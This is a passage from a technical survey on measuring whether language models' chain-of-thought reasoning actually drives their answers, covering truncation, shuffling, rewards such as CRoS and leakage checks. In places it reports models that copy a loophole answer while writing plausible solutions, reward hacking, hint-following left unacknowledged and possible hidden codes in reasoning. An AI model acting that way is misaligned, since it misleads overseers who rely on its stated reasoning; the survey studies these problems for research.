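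A curve can also rise because of which thoughts are included. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines the potential of a partial thought as the model's probability of reaching the right answer if it continues from there. The paper proves that potential rises on average along thoughts that end in a correct answer, and takes this as a sign that evidence accumulates. But selection alone guarantees the rise. Among people who won a bet on ten coin tosses, the chance of winning also rose on average from toss to toss. A truncation curve averaged over only the best-scoring thoughts will slope upwards for the same reason. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) keeps only reasoning that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so its results describe only successful reasoning.

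### Early answering, added mistakes and paraphrase

Truncation was first used to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they also replaced reasoning with dots. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks, cut its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. They then plotted how often this answer matched the one after the full reasoning. The area over that curve is zero if cutting never changes the answer, and larger if the answer depends on later sentences.

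In the added-mistakes test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. The table shows the area over the curve for both tests on five of the tasks.

| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
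| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model's LogiQA answers depended heavily on the reasoning but hardly improved because of it, and its HellaSwag answers got worse. These tests measure whether the model's own answer changes, not whether it improves. A likelihood gain measures how much the thought helps predict text that someone else wrote, so a truncation curve of likelihood gains shows whether the thought helps as well as whether it has an effect.

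The paraphrase test checks whether the exact wording of the reasoning carries hidden information. A second model reworded the opening without seeing the question, and the original model completed the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks. Lanham and colleagues didn't paraphrase the whole text because the last steps almost always state the answer, so the model would have repeated it.

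Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, ran similar tests in eight languages and measured the change in the log-probability of the model's answer. On knowledge questions, replacing one word of the reasoning with its antonym affected 4 percent of answers in English but 35 percent in Yoruba, a language with far less training text. The Yoruba figure covers only the 35 percent of outputs that were valid, compared with 97 percent in English. They conclude that models rely on written reasoning mainly when they can't recall the answer. By the same logic, a scorer that can already recall a document well may show a flat truncation curve even for a sound thought.

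The effect of keeping only the first third of the reasoning was not significantly linked to the amount of training text on knowledge questions, although the effects of the other interventions were. The paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as the antonyms did, which suggests that the paraphrases altered the content. A loss after paraphrasing is evidence of hidden information only if the meaning stayed the same.

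### Single scores from truncation curves

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reduce the curve to one number, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Let pₖ be the probability of the model's answer after the first k tokens of the thought, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

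JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are equal and at most 0.69 nats. If the full thought gives the answer a probability of 0.9, a cut that lowers it to 0.5 contributes 0.10, and a cut that lowers it to 0.1 contributes 0.37.

An average doesn't show the shape of the curve. Thought C would get a high score even if its first three quarters were padding, because the answer becomes likely only at the end. CIR also can't be applied directly to long continuations. The probability of a whole chapter is practically zero with or without a thought, so the divergence is practically zero too. Long continuations require log-probabilities instead.

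CIR did agree with an independent test of whether reasoning improved accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to reason on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, and also trained models to answer directly. In the models that reasoned, CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second measure tested whether the reasoning alone determines the answer. The direct models were about 5 points more accurate on average on tasks where both measures ended low. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were about 18 points more accurate.

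Truncating a model's reasoning can reveal a shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems with a loophole, such as the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. The models copied the answer but wrote plausible solutions. The TRACE method cuts the reasoning at several points, samples five answers at each and plots the average reward against the fraction of the reasoning kept. A large area under this curve means the model could earn the reward early in its reasoning. TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the model's average area before training.

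In one mathematics experiment, TRACE reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of nearly 1.0, while a larger model that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. The corresponding scores in programming were about 0.6 and below 0.1. TRACE's threshold relies on honest training not making early answers much better. This held for the honestly trained models in these experiments, but TRACE would also classify a model as cheating if it had learned to solve the problems without written reasoning.

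In likelihood scoring, the shape of the curve depends on how the target leaked. A target hidden in the context would already raise the score without any thought, so the gain could be small. If the writer recites the target from memory, the score would jump where the recitation begins.

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a truncation curve as part of a reward for creative writing. It computes the log-probability of a reference text after each step of the thought. A step that contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" counts as productive if it raises the log-probability, however slightly. The reward grows with the number of productive steps but levels off. A thought can contain productive steps without making the reference text more likely overall. For example, if the log-probability per token starts at −2.00 and goes to −2.30, −2.20, −2.50 and −2.40, the second and fourth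 steps raise it, but it ends lower than it started. The other part of the reward limits this problem because it ranks complete outputs by the probability they give the reference text.

### Flat stretches and hard problems

Reasoning after a flat stretch can still improve accuracy. *VERS* (2026) let a model reason until four trial answers in a row agreed. Stopping there and using the agreed answer gave 39.5 percent accuracy, while further reasoning raised it to 53.2 percent. When the model stopped reasoning at the same point but wrote a proper answer, it scored 49.4 percent, so the trial answers understated what it could do with the partial reasoning. *CALM* (2026) reports a similar loss on olympiad problems, with 46.0 percent accuracy when stopping at the first repeated trial answer and 56.4 percent with the full reasoning.

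An average likelihood curve can also be flat because the later sentences of the chain of thought improve the forecast for some texts and worsen it for others. Plotting the curves for individual texts would show this.

Task difficulty also matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K, 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of error also differed, since they changed numbers or operators on GSM8K but inserted false statements, such as a wrong conclusion, on the other two. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of error, they tested both kinds of error on GSM8K and on a harder arithmetic task.

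| Alteration | GSM8K: wrong answers (%) | Multistep arithmetic: wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statement | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Both kinds of error did more damage on the harder task. In a regression over all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8 percent. But on multistep arithmetic the kind of error made a difference of 46 points, so its average effect can be misleading.

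The automatic labels overstated how often the model followed errors on BIG-Bench Hard. Human annotators who checked a random sample found that it had followed the altered step in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent according to the labels, but the order of the three collections stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason, followed errors much less often, in between 3 and 17 percent of cases, and didn't show the same steady increase with difficulty. It often corrected the mistake, which a scorer can't do.

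These results suggest plotting likelihood curves separately for easy and hard tokens. Quiet-STaR's thoughts helped mainly with the hard ones, so a curve averaged over all tokens could be almost flat.

### Reordering words and steps

Shuffling keeps a thought's length, topic and vocabulary, so if predictions get worse, missing words can't be the reason. Word shuffling puts all the words in random order, so "John accused Louise" and "Louise accused John" become equivalent. Names and numbers survive, and sometimes they are enough to improve the scorer's predictions. In the earlier example, the thought "The capital of France is Paris" would probably still help predict the climate after word shuffling, because "Paris" is still there.

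Step shuffling reorders whole sentences or lines without changing their wording, so any statement that gives away the answer remains. Shuffling changes the order of the argument, how sentences refer to each other, and which sentence comes directly before the continuation.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the reasoning of three large models and had each model answer immediately afterwards. The cells below give percent accuracy for OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, in that order.

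| Reasoning supplied | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | CodeElo (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 / 91 / 89 | 56 / 50 / 63 | 58 / 71 / 79 |
| Lines shuffled | 78 / 91 / 90 | 46 / 43 / 61 | 56 / 71 / 79 |
| Words shuffled | 78 / 62 / 90 | 0 / 31 / 27 | 48 / 56 / 70 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1 / 3 / 16 | 13 / 27 / 21 | 27 / 44 / 56 |
| None | 0 / 4 / 0 | 8 / 22 / 0 | 36 / 44 / 47 |

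In mathematics, the order of the lines made almost no difference. The paper states that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point across all models and domains, but its results for code show losses of 2 to 10 points. Order probably matters more for code because the answer to a programming problem is itself an ordered text. Predicting a document may be closer to writing code than to extracting a number.

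One explanation for the mathematics result is that the reasoning states the answer, often several times, and the model copies it. To test this, Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's reasoning. Accuracy fell from 91.3 to 73.3 percent, so the stated answer helped. Shuffling the lines as well lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 71.3 percent. The model could still work out most answers from the remaining steps, even out of order, perhaps because a line such as "21 + 49 =" is enough by itself to produce the answer.

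Shuffling tokens did far more harm than shuffling words, presumably because it breaks up words and numbers. Most of that loss has nothing to do with the structure of the reasoning. Shuffling words also causes some unrelated loss, though less, especially in text prediction. After 200 words in random order, a scorer may predict more of the same and assign ordinary prose a lower probability.

Shuffling a thought from another text gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a text's own thought improves prediction by 0.30 nats per token in its original order and by 0.12 with its words shuffled, while the improvement from another text's thought falls from 0.10 to −0.04. Shuffling lowers the improvement by 0.18 for the text's own thought and 0.14 for the other, so only about 0.04 of the 0.18 is specific to the text's own thought. The rest probably comes from the unnatural text, or from breaking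 up generic advice that would help with either document.

Probabilities can also be insensitive to the order of reasoning steps. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) had models write ten solutions to each problem, then chose one using measures of the model's confidence, such as the probability it gave the words of the solution. Shuffling the steps before measuring confidence often made little difference to the accuracy of the chosen answers. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 95.6 percent on MATH-500 but fell from 52.0 to 44.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Kim and Kim conclude that such measures mostly capture fluency. The MATH-500 result is weak evidence for this, because even a random choice would do well if nearly all ten solutions were correct.

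### CRoS

In October 2026, Yu, Chen and colleagues based a reward on step shuffling in *CRoS* (Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs). They argue that truncation and added mistakes change the information in a thought as well as its structure, so an answer may change just because a useful fact is missing. CRoS therefore keeps every step and changes only the order.

It treats each non-empty line of a thought s as one step. Let ℓ(s) be the average log-probability per token of the model's final answer, given the question and s. The score of response r is

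F(r) = ℓ(s) − (1/M) × Σⱼ ℓ(s̃ⱼ)

where s̃₁ to s̃_M are shuffled versions of the thought and M is 2. A high score means that the answer becomes less likely when the lines are out of order.

Some random orders hardly differ from the original, so CRoS checks them with Kendall's rank correlation. For a thought of t lines, this is

τ = (C − D) / [t(t − 1)/2]

where C is the number of pairs of lines still in their original order and D is the number of reversed pairs. It is 1 for the original order and −1 for the exact reverse. CRoS accepts an order if τ is at most 0.3, and after 200 failed draws it takes the one with the lowest τ. For example, changing 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 1, 4, 3 reverses two of six pairs, so τ is 0.33 and CRoS rejects it. The order 3, 2, 1, 4 reverses three pairs and passes with τ = 0. The threshold rules out 9 of the 24 possible orders of four lines but only about 3 percent of the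 orders of twenty. CRoS doesn't score thoughts with fewer than four lines.

The scorer is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the model can't raise its score by changing the scorer. But the score then measures how much the original model depends on the order of the lines, and the trained model may use its thoughts differently.

Yu, Chen and colleagues tested the measures by taking one sentence that reveals the answer and inserting it at different positions in a thought. They argue that a good measure should give about the same score wherever the sentence appears. The early-answering score varied from 0.25 to 0.68, the added-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score only from 0.07 to 0.12.

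These ranges are on different scales, because early answering and added mistakes give the fraction of interventions that change the answer, while CRoS gives a difference in log-probability. The highest CRoS score is 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 2.7 times for early answering and 1.5 times for added mistakes. By this ratio, CRoS is no more stable than added mistakes. CRoS is also stable partly by design, because shuffling moves the inserted sentence to a random place regardless of where it started. The revealing sentence also stays in the text after every shuffle, so it can keep the score low even if the model would otherwise depend on the order.

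The method assumes that disturbing the order of a thought that contributes to the answer should make the answer less likely. The AIME results contradict this, at least for accuracy. GPT-OSS answered 4 percent of the problems correctly without its reasoning, 91.3 percent with it and 90.9 percent with the lines shuffled. A low CRoS score is therefore no evidence that a thought was useless, although shuffling might lower the answer's log-probability without reducing accuracy.

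Good reasoning can consist of steps that don't depend on one another, such as separate clues that point to the same suspect. CRoS would give such reasoning a low score. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) found that training on solutions with shuffled steps raised average accuracy on logic problems by 1.4 to 4.6 points, depending on the model and test, though one model got worse on one of the three datasets.

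A high score is also ambiguous. The line "So it must be the other one" makes no sense away from the line before it, so shuffling will damage a thought full of such references even if its reasoning is bad. Rewriting each line before shuffling so that it makes sense on its own would reduce this effect. The last line often states the conclusion, and shuffling usually moves it away from the answer. Keeping that line in place and shuffling the others would show how much of the loss comes from moving it.

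One could adapt the score to text prediction by replacing the model's answer with the real continuation. The likelihood gain would still have to be reported with the score, because a thought's effect can depend on its order even when the thought makes the continuation less likely.

### Rewarding the controls

Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on logic and number puzzles with an outcome reward, then repeated the training with one additional reward at a time. CRoS ranks the correct responses in each group by score and adds between −0.3 and 0.3 to their reward, so a correct response always earns more than an incorrect one in the same format. The accuracy column covers five kinds of puzzle that the model had not trained on. The last column is a score for giving in to misleading hints, such as a professor's wrong answer.

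| Additional reward | Mean thought length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 41.8 | 0.139 |
| Early answering | 350 | 34.2 | 0.154 |
| CIR | 316 | 34.2 | 0.191 |
| Added mistakes | 754 | 43.0 | 0.159 |
| CRoS | 1,762 | 46.8 | 0.218 |

The early-answering reward is highest when a thought doesn't reveal the answer before the end. A model can easily achieve this by leaving out useful intermediate results. After training with this reward, 27 percent of thoughts explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74 percent under CRoS. The added-mistakes reward is higher when errors in a thought go uncorrected. Training with it reduced the share of thoughts with signs of self-correction from 18 to 12 percent, and on one number puzzle the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80 to 31 percent.

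CRoS's accuracy advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. The test had 500 questions in total, so chance could easily move a score by two points. In a repeat with 2,500 questions at the same difficulty, CRoS scored 44.9 percent and the outcome reward 43.6. In a 12-billion-parameter model, CRoS led by an average of 3.0 points across five difficulty levels. The way the reward was scaled also mattered. With a larger weight and raw scores instead of ranks, CRoS averaged 34.5 percent across the difficulty levels, compared with 38.0 for the outcome reward alone.

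The harm from rewarding CIR also varies. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that rewarding CIR made reasoning more important without reducing accuracy, but they measured accuracy on the tasks used for training. The CRoS experiments also show only a small loss on training tasks, from 34.5 to 32.5 percent. The large loss appeared on unfamiliar puzzles, and it depended on the training data. When the model trained on number puzzles alone, it scored 43.4 percent on unfamiliar puzzles with the CIR reward, compared with 39.2 with the outcome reward and 45.0 with CRoS.

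Training with CRoS made the model more likely to acknowledge hints in its thoughts, but also more likely to follow them. When a misleading hint changed a correct answer, the thoughts acknowledged the hint in 34.0 percent of cases, compared with 18.8 percent after training with the outcome reward. If the sycophancy scores count the same kind of case, multiplying the averages suggests that the CRoS model followed hints without acknowledging them no less often than the outcome-trained model, in about 14 percent of cases compared with 11 percent.

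The CRoS model also refused less often on all three tests of whether a model declines questions it can't or shouldn't answer. On AbstentionBench, for example, it refused 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent under the outcome reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its thoughts is more likely to give an answer that appears in them, even when the question is unanswerable.

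## Leakage and scoring on held-out continuations

A thought that quotes the continuation would improve prediction more than dots or thoughts from other texts would. Its truncation curve could also look like that of a thought that works out a conclusion and states it last. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the thought's writer had read and to score the thought on text that did not influence it.

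### Four routes from the target to the thought

The simplest form of leakage occurs when the model writing the chain of thought is shown the continuation. Some training methods do this on purpose, since explaining a passage is easier than predicting it. RLP instead samples its thoughts from the preceding text alone.

The context may also contain or summarise the target, as VR-CLI's chapter synopsis does. The scorer reads the same context, so a thought can raise the score just by repeating the right sentence right before the continuation. Answers can also leak into the context unintentionally. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) audited Dr. Zero, an earlier method in which a model writes questions whose answers should require a search through several documents. With both base models tested, the question writer had done no search for more than 80 percent of the questions labelled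 as needing several steps. For most questions, the answer was already in the passage the question writer had started from.

The model that writes the thought may also have memorized the document in training, which is why VR-CLI uses recent books. If the same model scores the continuation, memorization raises the no-thought score too, so the gain may be small even when the thought reproduces the text. The gain is largest when only the model writing the thought has memorized the document.

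Finally, researchers may generate many thoughts and keep the one that scores best on the continuation. This selection leaks information about the continuation even if every thought was generated without access to it.

A correct guess from the context alone is not leakage. If a writer has seen only the opening of a physics paper and names the right temperature, the thought has predicted the text, even if it involved hardly any reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and then verifying the guess. It conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because a guessed answer gets the same reward as a derived one. The likelihood gain is also the same whether the thought guessed the answer or derived it.

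Some papers use the word "leakage" more broadly. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which passes one model's reasoning to another, counts leakage as starting at the first segment that states the correct answer, even if the model derived that answer itself. This measure therefore doesn't show where the answer came from.

### Choosing the best of many thoughts

Selection can make random guesses look like knowledge. Suppose the continuation is one of ten equally likely temperatures, and the scorer gives each a probability of 0.1 when it sees no thought. Each thought contains one of these temperatures, chosen at random, and the scorer then gives that temperature 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. The log probability of the correct temperature rises by 1.70 nats if the thought is right and falls by 0.69 nats if it is wrong.

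| Way of summarising the thoughts | Expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| Average of the individual gains | −0.45 |
| Logarithm of the average probability, over many thoughts | 0.00 |
| Best of 16 thoughts | 1.26 |

The thoughts are generated without information about the temperature, but at least one of 16 contains the correct value 81 percent of the time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the probabilities from 32 thoughts before taking the logarithm, which is a fair way to use many thoughts because the average includes the wrong ones. On their mathematical proofs, where training had shortened the thoughts to a few tokens, the score was the same with 32 thoughts as with one.

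The same bias appears with small, continuous differences. Suppose 16 thoughts have no true gain, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per token. The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best thought appears to gain about 0.09 nats per token. This apparent gain would be about 0.05 with four thoughts and 0.12 with 64.

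This variation comes from accidental matches between the words of a thought and the words of this particular continuation. It isn't ordinary measurement noise, because a scorer gives the same thought the same score every time. On fresh text the matches are different, and the expected gain of the chosen thought is zero. If half the variance came from differences between the thoughts that persist across texts, the chosen thought's expected gain on fresh text would be half its original lead, about 0.04 nats.

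Reinforcement learning also selects thoughts, since each update favours those that scored above their group's average. Accidental matches differ from text to text and should largely cancel out if the model sees each text only once. If it sees the same texts repeatedly, the weights can store which phrases worked for which text. A gain on the training texts may therefore include some of this memorisation, which the average gain of newly written thoughts on new texts excludes.

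Chance can also affect a reward that ignores the size of each gain, such as the count of productive steps in the creative-writing method OPERA. Jiang and colleagues ignore size so that local fluctuations can't dominate the reward, but if the steps had no real effect, roughly half would still count as productive.

The text used for selection also matters. When Jiang and colleagues prepared OPERA's initial training data, the model wrote several candidate steps after each word such as "wait" and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. This perplexity covers the prompt and the thought but not the reference text, so the choice can't leak the target, though it may favour bland writing. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which part of the reward was the likelihood of the model's own response. The average log-likelihood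 rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but a quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive. A model can't use this shortcut when the reward depends on a fixed continuation that somebody else wrote.

### Thoughts written with hindsight

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages with thoughts inserted between the passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote each thought after reading the preceding text and the passage that followed. In one example, the next passage introduces the centring of data, and the thought before it already explains why centring matters. Scoring this thought only by how much it raises the likelihood of the passage would count information GPT-4o-mini had already read as successful prediction.

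In a second set of experiments, the model wrote its own hindsight thoughts, and Ruan and colleagues used a measure that corrects for the hindsight. With X for the context, T for the thought and Y for the continuation, each thought gets the weight

w = p(T, Y | X) / q(T | X, Y)

where p is the model's probability without having seen the continuation and q its probability of writing the thought after seeing it. The logarithm splits into two parts:

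log w = log p(Y | X, T) − log [q(T | X, Y) / p(T | X)]

The left-hand part is the usual score of the continuation after the thought. The right-hand part is a penalty for hindsight, which is large if the model would rarely have written the thought without seeing the continuation. In the example of the ten temperatures, a writer who sees the answer always names it, but would name it only one time in ten without seeing it. If the thought then makes the scorer certain, the score is 0 and the penalty is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The total is −2.30, which equals the score without a thought (log 0.1), so copying the target into the thought doesn't improve the total.

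On average, w equals the model's probability for the continuation, averaged over all the thoughts it might write without seeing the continuation. The logarithm of an average over a few sampled weights tends to be too low, but more samples bring it closer to the true value. If only the best raw score is kept, more samples inflate the result.

Ruan and colleagues computed this measure with four thoughts per passage on 1,000 held-out documents, and it improved over successive rounds of training. Part of the improvement may come from the estimate getting closer to the true likelihood, because the estimate also depends on how well the model writes hindsight thoughts. They also scored the text without thoughts and saw similar results.

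Benchmark questions have no continuation to look at, so hindsight can't directly inflate benchmark scores. The model solved 25.4 percent of MATH problems after training on pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts added, and 5.7 percent after training on the same pages alone. Much of this gain may come from training on a stronger model's mathematics. Training on pages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten with added reasoning steps gave 19.4 percent, and training on the thoughts without pairing them with their passages gave 22.4 percent. Pairing made more difference on GSM8K, where the score was 33.6 percent with it and 20.2 percent without.

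Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, also let the writer read the whole document, but they put the thought after it, so the thought can't affect the document's probability. Their model had a much lower training loss than a model trained on documents alone, but they caution that the two losses aren't directly comparable. Thoughts made up about two thirds of the training text, and model-written text is usually easier to predict. If documents had a loss of 2.0 nats per token and thoughts 0.8, the average would be 1.2 even if the model predicted documents no better than before. A fair comparison would count only the document tokens. The method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 19.2 to 50.1 percent, which is evidence that the thoughts are good training data but doesn't show whether they help predict text.

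Reasoning written with knowledge of the answer can also be bad training data. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems. In one condition the model saw only the problem, and in the other it also saw the answer and had to write reasoning that led to it. They kept only solutions with the correct answer and trained a copy of the model on each set.

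| Training solutions | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024–2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 95.1 | 71.7 |
| Written towards the answer | 78.9 | 44.4 |

The original model scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500, so training on the first set did not lower the score. The hindsight solutions were shorter, but cutting the others to the same length made no difference. The instruction caused most of the drop. When the writer saw the answer but had to derive it before stating it, the trained copy scored 90.7 percent. With two more neutral instructions, it scored about 94 percent.

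A difference in starting ability may explain why Ruan's model improved after training on hindsight thoughts, which seems to contradict this result. Ruan's model was small and had a lot to learn from its teacher, while Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly all the test problems. Lee and colleagues themselves found that hindsight lowered the accuracy of an already strong model, whereas a model with room to improve still improved, but by less than it would have otherwise.

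### Held-out windows and documents

One way to detect copying and selection is to divide the continuation into two windows:

1. The writer reads only the context and writes one or more thoughts.
2. Researchers use the first window, for example the next 100 tokens, to reward the thoughts or choose between them.
3. They score the second window with the context and the true first window in view, once with the thought and once without it.

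The gain on the second window is

log p(W₂ | X, T, W₁) − log p(W₂ | X, W₁)

where W₁ and W₂ are the two windows. Both scores include W₁ because it usually reveals a good deal about W₂. By the chain rule, this gain and the gain on the first window add up to the gain on the whole continuation, so no part of the text counts twice. The table gives invented gains in nats per token for three thoughts.

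| Thought | First window | Second window, first hidden | Second window, first in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the first window | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Gives advice on style | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Infers the paper's main result | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The quotation helps with the second window only by supplying the first, so its gain disappears once the scorer is given the first window. The gain from an accidental match with the first window should disappear too. The style advice keeps most of its small gain because it applies to the whole document, so this design doesn't rule out a prompt effect. The design also fails if the writer has seen or memorised both windows. It can be too strict as well, since a sound inference about the next sentence alone would produce no gain on the second window.

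A more common design holds out entire documents from training. The trained model writes new thoughts for these documents, and researchers report the average gain without choosing among the thoughts. This rules out gains from what the model learned about the test documents in training. Related texts have to stay on the same side of the split, however. Chapters of one novel share a plot, and many websites publish the same news story, so a random split could put nearly the same text on both sides.

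A careful split can still fail if the model already knows the test material. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) points out that a thought written during training may mention facts reserved for the test, and a positive reward then reinforces them. The paper prevented this in one of its datasets by giving training and test material different prompt prefixes, so that the model's thoughts covered only entities from one set at a time. In text prediction, the same problem could arise if a model recalled a held-out article while predicting a related one, since training would strengthen the memory.

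Testing on documents published after the training cutoff guards against models having memorized the text. The publication date has to be later than the cutoffs of the writer and any other model that contributed to the thought. Leakage is still possible because some new documents contain old text, such as quotations, reprints and papers that circulated as drafts, and a writer with web access can look up new documents. The scorer's cutoff also matters, because if the scorer has memorized the document, even a good thought can do little to improve its predictions.

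If no recent documents are available, researchers can test for memorisation by giving the model the opening of a document and checking whether it reproduces the rest, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did for more than half of the MATH-500 problems. But a model that can't recite a paper may still have memorised its findings.

### Scoring without the context

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) remove the context when scoring. The model reads a passage, writes a thought, and then predicts the continuation from the thought alone. For Wikipedia articles, it reads 200 tokens, writes 50 and predicts the article's next 100. The reward is the log-probability the model assigns to the continuation after its thought, minus the log-probability an untrained copy assigns to the same continuation after its own thought.

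This training raised the normalised log-likelihood of Wikipedia continuations from −3.20 to −2.56 nats for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 4B hardly improved, from −3.03 to −3.01. The training includes ordinary fine-tuning on the continuations, which might account for part of Llama's gain. Most of the gain doesn't depend on it, because Llama still reached −2.65 when Viteri and colleagues left out the fine-tuning.

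A thought can earn this reward just by repeating the context. In one printed example, the passage is about apoptosis, a form of cell death. The trained model's thought summarizes the passage and keeps its final word fragment, "an", which the continuation completes with a "d". The continuation then lists several changes in dying cells, none of which appear in the thought. The untrained model's thought only comments on the technical style. The trained model's summary is far more useful than that comment to a scorer that isn't given the passage, but it would add very little for a scorer that is.

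A second version of the model, trained with the passage in view, scored −2.90, worse than the version that saw only thoughts. More context should make prediction easier, so the difference probably reflects how well each training run went rather than the quality of the thoughts.

Removing the context doesn't rule out leakage either. A 50-token thought could hold half of a 100-token continuation, although Viteri and colleagues argue that it can't copy the whole continuation. The design does ensure that the scorer depends on the thought. On 1,024 held-out examples, they damaged the thoughts in five ways and compared the loss with that of the model that also saw the passage. The Markovian model lost 0.24 nats more when they damaged 20 percent of the thought and 0.98 more when they damaged all of it. This is to be expected, because the Markovian model predicts from the thought alone.

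Removing the last fifth of the thought raised the Markovian model's loss by 0.25 nats more than the other model's, while removing the first fifth made almost no difference. This would fit thoughts that end by restating the last words of the passage, as the one about apoptosis does.

### Scoring with a different model

When a model scores its own thoughts, a gain can come from a private code that only this model can decode, or from changes to the weights that do the scoring. A separate, frozen scorer rules out both. Viteri and colleagues had Llama score the thoughts that Mistral wrote about Wikipedia articles. Llama's scores improved along with Mistral's own during training. On GSM8K, Llama's thoughts likewise became increasingly useful to three other models (Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2). Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2, which is much smaller, couldn't decode a sophisticated hidden message.

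The GSM8K result is weak evidence about reasoning, though. The thought the paper prints for that test ends by stating the answer, that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest, and even a weak model can copy a number. A leaked answer would help other models just as much. The Wikipedia result is a better test of text prediction, but a summary of the passage written by one model would also help another.

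### Copied words and leak penalties

To check for copied wording, researchers can search for runs of five or more words that appear in both the thought and the continuation but not in the context. They can mask these words in the thought and rescore the continuation. Or they can exclude the matching words in the continuation from the score, which keeps the thought grammatical. Suppose a thought gains 60 nats over a 200-token continuation, or 0.30 per token, and 45 of those nats come from one copied 12-token phrase. Without that phrase, the gain is 15 nats over 188 tokens, or 0.08 per token.

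An overlap may result from good reasoning, so masking can remove real predictions as well as leaked ones. Masking also misses paraphrases. *Reasoning that Travels* uses exact matching only when the answers are whole numbers. For other tasks, it uses a language model to find where the reasoning first states the answer.

The position of the answer is also a weak clue to leakage. Lee and colleagues found that the answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47 percent of solutions written with hindsight and 27 percent of those written without it. Such a difference across many thoughts may show that something is wrong, but it can't identify a leak in any single thought.

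A training method can also build a check of this kind into its reward. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a model, the refiner, to rewrite questions so that other models answer them more accurately. To stop it from putting the answer into the question, they subtract a penalty when

perplexity(answer | original question) / perplexity(answer | rewritten question) > τ

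where a separate judge model supplies the perplexities and τ is a fixed threshold. The logarithm of this ratio is the likelihood gain per token, so the penalty applies to any gain above log τ. With a threshold of 2, for example, that would be 0.69 nats.

This penalty makes sense for a question, which shouldn't contain its own answer. Applied to thoughts, it would punish the most successful predictions, and it could also miss a leak in a long continuation. If a thought copies a 20-token sentence from a 400-token continuation and raises the log-likelihood of each copied token by 2 nats, the average gain over the continuation is only 0.1 nats per token, a perplexity ratio of 1.11.

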